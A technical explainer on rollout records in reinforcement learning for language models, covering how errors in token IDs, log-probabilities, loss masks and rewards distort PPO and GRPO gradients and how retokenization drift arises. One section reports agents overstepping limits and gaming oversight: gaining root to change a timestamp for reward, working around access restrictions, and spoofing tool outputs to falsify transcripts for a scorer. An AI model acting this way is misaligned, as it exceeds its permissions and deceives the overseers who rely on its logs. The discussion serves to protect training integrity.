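# Recomputing log-probabilities and loss masks in the trainer instead of trusting rollout records

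## What a rollout record contains and how the trainer uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model produces an answer, a grading program scores it, and an optimization algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to train models to solve mathematics problems, write code and use software tools over many steps.

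Sampling and training usually run in separate programs. The rollout engine, inference software such as vLLM or SGLang, samples the model's answers. The trainer, software such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the loss and updates the weights. Developers separate them mainly because sampling is slow. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries, a single batch of long answers from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours to generate. If a system alternates between sampling and training, its training GPUs sit idle during sampling. The common solution is to put the two programs on separate groups of GPUs and connect them with a buffer that stores finished answers.

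Each entry in that buffer is a rollout record, which stores the data from one attempt, or trajectory. It contains the tokens the model produced, how probable each one was at the time, and which of them count in training. The system's designer has to decide how much of this record the trainer should rely on and how much it should recompute.

### From prompt to record

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, each with an integer ID. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the rollout engine samples one. Software stores the natural logarithm of that token's probability, called the log-probability. A value of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less probable tokens. Logarithms help because, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* points out, the product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small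 for a computer to represent, while the sum of their logarithms does not.

Suppose a user asks a model with a calculator tool to compute 17 × 23. A chat template, the rule that turns a list of messages into one sequence, converts the request into five prompt tokens. The rollout engine then samples four tokens that form a call to the calculator. The harness, the program that runs the agent loop, parses the call, runs the calculator and appends the output, which is three tokens long. The rollout engine continues from this longer sequence and samples two final tokens. A grading program compares the answer with the correct one and assigns a reward of 1, and the system writes the record to storage.

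| Position | Tokens | Source | Loss mask | Probability | Recorded log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Compute 17 × 23 . | prompt | 0 | – | – |
| 6 | calc | model | 1 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 7 | ( | model | 1 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| 8 | 17×23 | model | 1 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 9 | ) | model | 1 | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| 10–12 | result = 391 | tool | 0 | – | – |
| 13 | 391 | model | 1 | 0.60 | −0.511 |
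| 14 | . | model | 1 | 0.99 | −0.010 |

The numbers are invented, and a real chat template would also insert tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the six model tokens gives a joint probability of about 0.20, and adding their logarithms gives a joint log-probability of about −1.59.

The "Source" column is the token provenance: whether a token came from the model, the prompt, a tool or the chat template. The loss mask follows from it. It is one bit per token, with 1 for tokens that contribute to the loss and 0 for the rest. A complete record of the example would have these fields:

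| Field | Content | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | the integer for every token, in order | 14 integers |
| Log-probabilities | the value the rollout engine stored for each token it sampled | 6 values |
| Loss mask | one bit per token | five 0s, four 1s, three 0s, two 1s |
| Turn and episode boundaries | where each model turn and the whole trajectory begin and end | model turns at 6–9 and 13–14 |
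| Weight version | which update of the weights the rollout engine was using | for instance, version 40 |
| Reward | the grade, which many systems store alongside the rest | 1 |

Libraries arrange these fields differently. The open-source library verl, described in *Agent Loop*, splits the sequence once, at the end of the prompt. For the example, its prompt field would hold 5 token IDs and its response field the other 9, including tool output, with a response mask of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The basic unit in rLLM, another library, is a single model call. The example would become two units, one with 5 input and 4 generated tokens and one with 12 input and 2 generated tokens, each with log-probabilities for the generated tokens. Fireworks AI, which sells training and inference as a service, uses three lists of equal length (tokens, log-probabilities and loss mask) plus a reward. A trajectory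 can have several such segments if they all have the same reward.

### From record to gradient step

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. For a language model the action $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, the situation $s_t$ is everything before it, and the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

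$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. A positive advantage raises the token's log-probability, and a negative one lowers it.

The sum includes only the model's own tokens. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The calculator returns 391 whatever the model's weights are, so the environment's probabilities contribute no gradient. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, shows that they also cancel in the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two policies. The loss mask is therefore 0 at positions 10 to 12. A 1 there would train the model to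 predict the calculator's output, which is a different objective.

How the trainer gets the advantage depends on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same prompt and compares them with each other, usually as

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the reward. If the example is one of four attempts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantage is then +1, and all six model tokens receive it.

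Trainers often take more than one gradient step on the same batch, since sampling a new one is expensive. After the first step, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), and GRPO after it, allow for this by measuring how far each token's probability has moved. Three policies are involved:

- The behavior policy $\mu$ is the distribution from which the rollout engine actually sampled the tokens. In a correct record, the recorded log-probability is $\log \mu(a_t \mid s_t)$.
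- The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen reference point that stays the same for all the gradient steps on one batch.
- The current policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which changes at every gradient step.

The PPO ratio compares the current policy with the old one:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \exp\big(\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big).$$

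With the loss mask $m_t$ written out, the clipped loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad N = \sum_t m_t.$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. Li gives 0.2 as the typical value of $\epsilon$. $N$ is 6 for the example alone, but Fireworks AI divides by the number of trainable tokens in the whole batch.

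The token at position 6 has an old probability of 0.50 and an advantage of +1. If training has raised its probability to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the gradient pushes the probability further up. At 0.65 the ratio is 1.3, and the minimum is the clipped value, 1.2. That value is a constant, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage were −1 at the same ratio of 1.3, the minimum would be the unclipped term, and the gradient would push the probability back down until the ratio fell below 0.8. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move a token's probability in the direction its advantage favors, and the old probability, as the ratio's denominator, sets that limit.

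Standard PPO assumes that the old policy and the behavior policy are the same, but in practice they can differ. The rollout engine may have used an older version of the weights, which is why the record needs to include the weight version. Fireworks AI lets users set how many versions a record may lag behind, where zero means that every batch comes from the current version. Even with identical weights, the rollout engine and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same token, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed with vLLM and FSDP.

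There are two ways to fill in the old policy. The trainer can copy the recorded log-probabilities, so that $\pi_{\text{old}} = \mu$, an arrangement known as bypass. Or it can run its own forward pass over the recorded tokens before the first gradient step and use the recomputed log-probabilities. In the second case every ratio starts at 1, up to small numerical effects, because the old and current policies are then the same weights in the same software. The trainer can also compare the two sets of values through a second ratio,

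$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and multiply each token's term in the loss by it. If the trainer computes 0.48 for the token at position 6 and the record has 0.50, then $w_t$ is 0.96. This weight corrects for the gap between the policy that sampled the data and the policy that anchors the clip, while $r_t$ tracks the change since the batch began.

Trainers either use the recorded log-probabilities or recompute them. Fireworks AI's reference training loops compute the clipped loss against the log-probabilities captured during sampling. Li describes a setting that switches between the two methods, and recomputing requires one extra forward pass. When the trainer bypasses recomputation, an error in a recorded log-probability directly enters the denominator of the PPO ratio.

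### How a record can become wrong

A trainer could take every field in the rollout record as given, or it could rebuild some of them. It has its own copy of the weights, so it can compute a probability for any token sequence, and it can derive the loss mask again if it knows where each token came from. It cannot compute which tokens the rollout engine drew, and a transcript of the conversation is not enough to establish them. Fireworks AI's *Cookbook* states, "Messages alone cannot prove what the rollout policy sampled." Every design therefore depends on the record for at least the sampled tokens, and the value of rebuilding the other fields depends on what might have gone wrong.

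Ordinary software bugs are one source of error. A model's output at each position is a prediction for the next position, so code that extracts log-probabilities has to offset the predictions and tokens by one place. The sample code in the RLHF Book does this by dropping the last prediction and the first token. Without the offset, each token would get a probability from the wrong position, and the numbers would still look like log-probabilities. A recorded value can also be computed correctly but come from a different distribution than the one used for sampling. In August 2025, Yao and colleagues reported that the then-current vLLM engine could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, so they had to patch it.

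Even a harness without bugs can cause mismatches, because it works with messages and the trainer works with tokens. Between turns, the harness may slightly reformat a tool call's arguments, and even unchanged text can get different token IDs when it is tokenized again. Suppose the harness in the example adds a space inside the calculator call before it requests the second turn. The model would then sample "391" after a version of tokens 6 to 9 that it never produced, and a record that joins the two turns into one sequence would attach the log-probabilities at positions 13 and 14 to the wrong context. Some harnesses also rewrite their history on purpose. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind SGLang, notes that coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex start subagents while they run and compact their context by replacing a long history with a shorter one. When a prompt no longer continues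 the earlier tokens exactly, Fireworks AI ends the training segment and starts a new one from the prompt that the model actually read.

Storage adds the risk of a corrupted file. A truncated list is easy to catch because its length no longer matches the others, but a changed number is harder to catch because it can still be plausible. If the log-probability at position 9 changed from −0.051 to −0.51, the token's probability would fall from 0.95 to 0.60, which is also a plausible value.

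A team that rents sampling capacity from an outside provider receives token IDs and log-probabilities from machines it does not control. The provider could serve a cheaper, lower-precision copy of the model, or weights older than the version it reports, and the team could not detect either from the record's format.

Finally, the agent itself could change the record if its tools reach the place where the system writes or stores it. In Fireworks AI's reference setup, the program that records tokens and log-probabilities runs inside the agent's own sandbox, next to the harness, although the company also supports a central gateway. Agents have gained control of their environments during training. OpenAI's technical report on a security incident in July 2026 describes a training task that told an agent to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the interface did not allow. The agent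 found that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access, changed the time, and received a positive reward. An agent with that much access to a sandbox that also held the recorder could probably have changed its own record.

No public report appears to describe an agent that altered the records used to train it, but agents have acted outside their assigned tasks in other ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. These cases had minimal real-world impact.

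The closest known case concerns evaluation transcripts. As of June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the independent evaluation group METR, contained no agent that had effectively erased evidence from its transcripts or logs. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation came to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents replaced part of the system that executes tool calls, so that one command appeared in the transcript while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". However, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors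 see.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile as written, but they may describe different things. METR saw no agent succeed in editing earlier entries, and the false outputs reached the transcript through the normal channel. If the same thing happened in a training run, every field in the record would be accurate, because the model did read those tool tokens and its own tokens did have the recorded probabilities. Only the implied link between the command and its output would be false, and recomputing every log-probability would not reveal the error.

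## What changes in the gradient when a recorded field is wrong

Each field of the rollout record enters the gradient at a different place, so some errors do much more damage than others. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write one token's gradient as a product of four terms: a switch for clipping, the advantage, the PPO ratio and the gradient of the token's log-probability. With the loss mask and the divisor added, the token's contribution to the update is

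$$g_t = \frac{m_t}{N}\; c_t\; A_t\; r_t\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The switch $c_t$ is 0 if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\epsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\epsilon$. Otherwise it is 1.

At the first gradient step in the calculator example, the weights have not changed yet, and we assume that the rollout engine and the trainer agree exactly on every probability. With a correct record, every ratio is 1 and the advantage is +1, so each of the six model tokens has a coefficient of 1/6. The prompt and tool tokens have a coefficient of 0.

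### The loss mask

Suppose the mask wrongly has a 1 at positions 10 to 12, which hold the calculator's output. $N$ rises from 6 to 9, each model token's weight falls from 1/6 to 1/9, and the tool tokens get the remaining third of the total weight. Because this attempt succeeded, the update makes the tool's output more likely. In a failed attempt, it would make that output less likely.

The tool tokens' share of the gradient can be much larger than a third. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so tokens the model expected produce small gradients. For the six model tokens, these derivatives total 1.26. If the model gave each of the three tool tokens a probability of 0.2, they would add 2.4, about two-thirds of the new total. Tool output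 can be very hard to predict. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masks the returned rows partly because training on them would reward the model for memorizing the contents of particular databases.

Experiments differ on how much harm this error causes. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a search engine and left retrieved text out of the sum, the divisor and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and PPO, average accuracy was 0.431 with this mask and 0.343 without it. *Tool-Star* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools, and removing the mask made the reward collapse to −1, the lowest possible value. This problem had not appeared in earlier work with a single tool.

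Training on tool output is not always harmful. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) included terminal output in the loss during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. After GRPO, their 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 7.2% of attempts at a set of terminal tasks, compared with 5.6% for a model fine-tuned only on actions. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on single attempts but solved more tasks when it had 16 tries. However, their loss always raises the probability of the real output. If a mask error lets tool output into the GRPO loss, GRPO multiplies that term by the advantage, so the model would learn to predict the outputs that accompany success, whether or not its next tool call would produce them.

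The opposite error sets the mask to 0 at a model token. If this happens at position 8, the calculator's argument, the model gets no credit for a good argument or penalty for a bad one, and the other five tokens' weights rise to 1/5 each. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), on training agents that play several roles, derives the resulting bias. Apart from the change in the divisor, the bias is zero only if the omitted tokens' advantage-weighted gradients average to zero. Random omissions mostly reduce the amount of data, but omissions that depend on the outcome are worse. If a bug masked both failed attempts in a group of four, the update would reinforce the successes without penalizing the failures.

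The choice of old policy also changes the effect of a mask error that includes tool tokens in the loss. The rollout engine stores no log-probability for these tokens, so a format that requires lists of equal length needs a filler value for them. If the filler is 0, which corresponds to probability 1, a tool token with probability 0.2 has a ratio of 0.2 under bypass. That cuts its gradient by 80% if the advantage is positive and removes it if the advantage is negative. Under recompute-only, the ratio is 1 and the token gets its full gradient whatever the sign of the advantage.

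### Recorded log-probabilities

Under bypass, if the record differs from the true log-probability by $\delta$, the ratio at the first step is

$$r_t = \exp\big(\log p - (\log p + \delta)\big) = e^{-\delta}.$$

The token at position 6 has a true log-probability of −0.693. With a clip range of 0.2, an error of 0.5 in either direction has these effects:

| Recorded value | Ratio $r$ | Advantage $A$ | $rA$ | $\text{clip}(r)A$ | Minimum | Effect on the gradient |
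|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.193 (too low) | 1.65 | +1 | 1.65 | 1.20 | 1.20 | removed |
| −1.193 (too low) | 1.65 | −1 | −1.65 | −1.20 | −1.65 | multiplied by 1.65 |
| −0.193 (too high) | 0.61 | +1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.61 | multiplied by 0.61 |
| −0.193 (too high) | 0.61 | −1 | −0.61 | −0.80 | −0.80 | removed |

The gradient is zero when the minimum selects the clipped term. A recorded log-probability that is too low raises the ratio, which magnifies the gradient of tokens with negative advantage and, if the error exceeds 0.18, removes the gradient of tokens with positive advantage. A record that is too high weakens the gradient of tokens with positive advantage and, if the error exceeds 0.22, removes it for tokens with negative advantage. The storage error described earlier, which changed −0.051 to −0.51 at position 9, would give a ratio of 1.58 and remove that token's gradient if its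 advantage is positive.

The error also affects later gradient steps on the same batch, because it moves the clipping limits. With a correct record, a reward can raise the probability at position 6 from 0.50 to about 0.60 before clipping stops it. If the recorded log-probability is 0.5 too high, the limit is 0.99. A penalty can lower the probability to about 0.40 with a correct record, but to 0.24 if the recorded log-probability is 0.5 too low.

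Errors can be much larger when the recorded log-probability is too low than when it is too high. A valid log-probability cannot exceed 0, so a record that is too high cannot push the ratio below the token's own probability, which is 0.95 at position 9. The ratio has no corresponding upper limit. A record that is too low by 5 gives a ratio of 148, and if the advantage is negative, the clipped loss multiplies the penalty by 148 unless the trainer also truncates the ratio.

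The same error in a recorded probability changes the ratio more for unlikely tokens. If the recorded probability is 0.04 too low, the ratio is 1.04 for a token with a true probability of 0.95 and 1.67 for one with a true probability of 0.10. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that even in ordinary training, ratios vary more for low-probability tokens, which makes clipping more likely.

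Some evidence suggests that clipping matters more than the ratio's size. Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle with two gradient steps per batch. Replacing the ratio with 1 in the gradient while keeping the clip made little difference. Removing the clip made training unstable, although one variant of GRPO stayed stable without it for the 300 steps they ran. This suggests that mild rescaling is tolerable, but they did not test false records.

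Wang and Wang (2026), in *Draw Once*, measured how noisy ratios affect training. They exported the same 0.6-billion-parameter model several times in an 8-bit number format, with fresh random rounding each time. Although the underlying weights had not changed, 16.3% of sampled tokens had a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. They then trained on logic puzzles with a sampler that was one export behind. Clipping removed the gradient of 6.33% of response tokens, and accuracy on held-out puzzles averaged 34.3% over training. Reusing the same rounding thresholds at every export reduced the share of clipped tokens to 0.05% and raised average accuracy to 53.7%. This accuracy gap narrowed when they used a plain policy gradient. The noise came from real differences between the exported models rather than from corrupted records, but clipping does not depend on what caused a ratio.

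Such errors may not show up in training curves. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in TRL, an open-source training library, that used a sequence's average ratio instead of each token's own ratio. The bug distorted the gradient of the penalty for drifting from a reference model, but the training loss still fell normally.

Under recompute-only, the ratio at the first step is 1 whatever the record contains, so a wrong recorded value has no effect. But the trainer also ignores real differences between the behavior policy and the old policy. In a test with artificial advantages, *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a resulting bias of 3.1% to 3.4% of the gradient's size for several common 16-bit implementations and 11.4% for 8-bit weights.

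Mismatch correction brings the recorded value back through the weight $w_t$. An error of 0.5 then multiplies the token's gradient by 1.65 or 0.61, regardless of the advantage's sign. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, describes two options that can spread the error further:

- A filter can set the loss mask to 0 wherever the ratio leaves a chosen range, such as 0.6 to 1.4. A record 0.5 too low would remove the token completely.
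- The trainer can multiply the ratios of all tokens in a sequence and give every token the result. Small errors then accumulate: if each of 1,000 recorded values is 0.01 too low, the product is about 22,000 before any truncation.

### Token IDs and context

Suppose the ID at position 8 changes, so the record contains "17×28" instead of "17×23", and the model gives the false token a probability of 0.02. Under recompute-only, the ratio is 1, and the update reinforces a call that the model never made. The derivative with respect to the false token's logit is 0.98, compared with 0.20 for the real token, so the gradient on the false token's logit is about five times as large.

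Bypass happens to provide some protection. The recorded log-probability still belongs to the real token, so the ratio is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, and the false reward almost disappears. In a failed attempt, clipping would remove the false penalty. This works only if the false token is much less likely than the real one. If their probabilities are similar, the ratio stays near 1 and the error reaches the gradient.

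A changed ID also affects every later model token, even when the changed token has a mask of 0, because the trainer scores the later tokens under a prefix that the model never saw. *ReToolSQL* keeps tool output in the context because later turns depend on it. If the calculator's result were recorded as 319 instead of 391, the model's answer at position 13 would still be 391. Recompute-only would then train the model to contradict its calculator. Under bypass, if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.01 in the altered context, the ratio would be 0.017 and the effect would be small.

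Cutting the context causes the same problem. A record missing the first turn would train the model to answer "391" without a calculation, and one missing the prompt would train it to answer without a question.

### Boundaries, reward and weight version

In GRPO all tokens of an attempt share one advantage, so a false episode end changes which tokens share a reward. If the record ends the example after position 12, the shortened attempt contains no answer, and a grader would give it 0. The group's rewards then change from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The four tokens of the calculator call now have an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1, so the update discourages a correct call. The advantage of the remaining success rises from +1 to +1.73, and that of the two failures rises from −1 to −0.58.

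A wrong reward has the same effect on the advantages without changing any tokens. It can also create a gradient where there should be none. Four successful attempts all have an advantage of 0, but if one reward is wrongly recorded as 0, that attempt's advantage becomes −1.73 and the others' become +0.58.

Some trainers discard an attempt because of how it ended. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks every token of an attempt that is too long, takes too many turns or never produces an answer. Under such a rule, an incorrect record of how an attempt ended could remove the entire attempt from the loss.

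Turn boundaries affect the gradient when the trainer computes one ratio per turn. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this ratio is the product of the turn's token ratios. If the recorded log-probability at position 6 is 0.5 too low, the ratio for the whole first turn is 1.65, and clipping removes the reward of all four tokens. If a missing boundary also merges the two turns, the last two tokens lose their reward too.

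The weight version does not appear in the loss, so a false version number affects the gradient only indirectly. It can lead the trainer to accept a record that is too old, or to compare recorded log-probabilities with values from the wrong weights. Under recompute-only, the ratio starts at 1 even for an old record, so the loss does not show that the record is old.

### Which fields need the most protection

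Token IDs need the most protection, because errors in them spread to later tokens and the trainer cannot rebuild them. Rewards and episode boundaries come next, since one error can reverse the sign of a whole attempt's contribution to the gradient and change the contributions of the other attempts in its group. A wrong mask can be just as harmful, but the trainer can rebuild it if the record of where each token came from is reliable. Recorded log-probabilities are critical under bypass but do not affect the loss under recompute-only.

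| Field | Effect of an error | Can the trainer rebuild it alone? | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs, including prompt and tool tokens | Trains on a false action or under a false context; often weaker under bypass, full strength under recompute-only | No | Hashes and signatures; tests of whether the model sampled the tokens |
| Reward and episode boundaries | Change the size or sign of the advantage for a whole attempt and its group | Only if it can rerun the grader on a reliable transcript | Hashes and signatures |
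| Loss mask and turn boundaries | Train on tool output, or remove a model token's reward or penalty; can change turn-level ratios | Yes, with reliable token provenance | Rebuilding the mask from provenance |
| Log-probabilities | Under bypass, remove or rescale a token's gradient; under recompute-only, none; under mismatch correction, rescale or filter it | Approximately, with an extra forward pass | Comparing recorded with recomputed values |
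| Weight version | Lets old data into training or makes comparisons unreliable | No | Signed version numbers; comparing log-probabilities under the stated weights |

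## Establishing which tokens the model produced and which carry loss

In principle, a trainer could do without stored token IDs, because the harness keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as user, assistant or tool. The trainer could apply the chat template to this list, tokenize the result, and set the loss mask to 1 for text in assistant messages. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes this as the loop that everyone writes first and identifies two problems with it. Tokenizing the whole conversation at the end discards the boundaries between turns, so the trainer has to work out which tokens came from the model. The new token IDs can also differ from the ones the model sampled.

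Developers call this difference retokenization drift. The term comes from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a joint article with the team behind Agent Lightning, Microsoft's framework for training agents. Drift can happen because a string has more than one tokenization, because the chat template removes text, or because software parses a tool call and writes it out again.

### One string, two tokenizations

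A tokenizer always encodes a given string the same way, but several token sequences can decode to that string. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a model samples "Hel" and "lo" as separate tokens. The software decodes them to "Hello", then re-encodes the text as the single token "Hello". The trainer would then compute a gradient for a token that the model didn't sample.

Suppose the vocabulary in the calculator example contains a token "calc(" as well as "calc" and "(". Re-encoding would merge positions 6 and 7 and leave five model tokens for six recorded log-probabilities. A length check would catch this, but re-encoding can also move a boundary without changing the number of tokens, as when "H" and "AVING" become "HAV" and "ING". The length check would then pass, even though some log-probabilities would be paired with the wrong tokens.

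This kind of drift affects few tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) sampled about 2,000 answers for each of 12 combinations of model and task, then decoded and re-encoded them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, re-encoding changed the tokens in 4.1% of answers to school mathematics problems, or 5.2% with a chat template. In every other combination, it changed at most 0.39% of answers. The changed tokens never exceeded 0.08% of all sampled tokens. Of the 274 places where the two sequences differed, re-encoding merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in 8.

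To measure the effect on training, Dong and Qin deliberately split some tokens in two and compared the resulting weight update with the update on the original tokens. Splitting one random token per answer, or about one token in 25, shifted the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with different answers. These shifts partly shared a direction across batches, so they would not fully average out. But one token in 25 is about 50 times the highest natural rate. Even when they split a tenth of the tokens throughout training, the effect on accuracy was uncertain. Models trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Re-encoding alone therefore probably does little harm in most training runs.

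When it does cause harm, reweighting the tokens is unlikely to repair it. Dong and Qin prove this for a simple model that generates one of four strings: aa, ab, ba or bb. Suppose it samples ab. If each string is a single token, the model has one probability distribution over all four. A gradient step of size $\lambda$ lowers the logit of every other string $s$ by $\lambda\pi(s)$, which changes the ratio between ba and bb:

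$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)} = \lambda\,\big(\pi(bb) - \pi(ba)\big).$$

With probabilities of 0.3 for ba and 0.1 for bb, the change is $-0.2\lambda$. If each letter is a token instead, the model has separate distributions for the first letter, for the letter after a, and for the letter after b. Training on a sampled ab doesn't change the distribution after b, so the ratio between ba and bb stays the same whatever weights the trainer uses. The two tokenizations can therefore produce the same update only if the step is zero. In a real network, shared weights connect these distributions, so the proof does not apply directly, but all five loss functions tested on real models left a substantial difference between the two updates.

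### Missing reasoning and rewritten tool calls

Chat templates and parsers can change the text as well as the tokens. Some templates remove old reasoning to save context space. According to LMSYS, the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop any assistant reasoning that comes before the last user message. This may be sensible in a chat, but some harnesses, such as Terminus-2, send terminal output as user messages, so these templates drop all earlier reasoning each time new output arrives.

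Suppose the model in the calculator example had written a line of reasoning before its tool call, and the harness had returned the result as a user message. The model would have had its reasoning in context when it sampled the call but not when it sampled the answer, so no single token sequence gives both turns the context they had. If the trainer re-rendered the finished conversation, the reasoning tokens would get no credit, and the trainer would score the call as if the model had made it without reasoning.

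The usual solution is a modified template that keeps all reasoning. *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, an account by a developer who rewrote this part of verl, explains that verl uses such a template by default. But the deployed product's template may still remove old reasoning, so the model would receive different histories in training and in use.

Tool calls change because the harness parses them into structured data to run the tool, and on the next turn the template writes that data out again with its own formatting. A model might write `{"expr":"17*23"}`, and the template might produce `{"expr": "17*23"}` with an extra space. *renderers* (2026), from the reinforcement learning tools company Prime Intellect, gives the example of a model that writes `false`. The parser turns this into a Python value, which Python then writes as `False`.

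Some software also repairs the model's mistakes. Prime Intellect found that a function in the coding harness OpenCode could change the tool name `Bash` to `bash`. Parsers may also correct invalid JSON. As the vLLM project points out, this hides the model's errors, so training cannot remove them. The trainer could even reward the model for a valid tool call when the model wrote an invalid one.

In a few test cases Dong and Qin constructed, rewriting a parsed tool call changed the text in all nine, and reapplying a chat template changed it in four of six. These cases do not show how often such changes happen in real training, but they suggest that parsing and templates alter a conversation much more readily than plain re-encoding does. This may help explain why *AT²PO* (2026), on training search agents over several turns, attributes most of the instability in its early runs to retokenization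 drift. It compares passing text between turns with passing token IDs, and switching to token IDs could also have removed changes caused by templates or parsers.

### Keeping the sampled tokens in one buffer

The alternative is known as token-in, token-out. The system passes token IDs between turns and, in Hugging Face's words, must "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". It keeps one buffer for each trajectory and only adds to the end of it. The calculator example would fill the buffer as follows:

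| Step | Tokens appended | Provenance | Loss mask | Buffer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Render and tokenize the user's request | 5 | prompt | 0 | 5 |
| Send the buffer to the rollout engine, which samples a tool call | 4 | model | 1 | 9 |
| Decode a copy of the call, parse it and run the calculator | none | – | – | 9 |
| Tokenize the calculator's result | 3 | tool | 0 | 12 |
| Send the buffer again, and the rollout engine samples the answer | 2 | model | 1 | 14 |

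The harness uses the parsed call only to run the tool and never converts it back into tokens. The system labels each group of tokens as it adds them, so the loss mask is complete when the trajectory ends. This requires a rollout engine that accepts and returns token IDs. vLLM added an option to return them in version 0.10.2 because the interface that most agents use had returned only text.

The tool result still needs the chat template, which surrounds it with markers and opens the next assistant turn. Hugging Face obtains these tokens in four steps:

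1. Render and tokenize a short dummy conversation that ends with a tool call.
2. Render and tokenize it again with the real tool result added, plus the opening of the next assistant turn.
3. Check that the second sequence begins with the whole of the first.
4. Append the remaining tokens to the buffer.

The check in step 3 tests whether the template is prefix-preserving, which means that adding a tool message leaves all earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face ran it on 19 families of open-weight models, and 18 passed without modification. Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty reasoning block before an assistant message only if that message is the last one, so adding a tool result removes the block. Changing one condition in the template fixes this.

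This result is encouraging, but the test uses one short conversation and adds only tool messages. A harness that also adds user or system messages needs a broader test. LMSYS describes such tests for Miles, a system for training models with reinforcement learning. They cover harnesses that add only tool messages, tool and user messages, or tool, user, and system messages. Most of the supported models work with all three kinds of harness, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 work only with the kind that adds just tool messages.

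Many harnesses can send and receive only messages, so a server between the harness and the rollout engine has to hold the buffer. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a server that receives the full message history on every turn, finds the part it has already stored, and tokenizes only the rest. The server also overrides any token fields the agent supplies. Some harnesses return slightly altered messages, so users can choose how strictly the server compares them with the stored ones. The loosest built-in setting compares only the role and visible text and ignores tool calls. Two turns that call different tools can then count as the same message, and the trainer may keep a call that does not belong to that history.

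The buffer must also be the prompt that the model reads. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the mismatch that arises if software restores the sampled tokens only after the next turn. Let $p$ be the first prompt, $a$ the sampled response, $\hat{a}$ its re-encoded version and $\Delta$ the new messages. The model samples its next response after reading $p \parallel \hat{a} \parallel \Delta$, where $\parallel$ denotes concatenation. If the software later replaces $\hat{a}$ with $a$, the trainer scores the next response after $p \parallel a \parallel \Delta$, which the model never read. Fireworks therefore requires any change to the prompt to happen before sampling.

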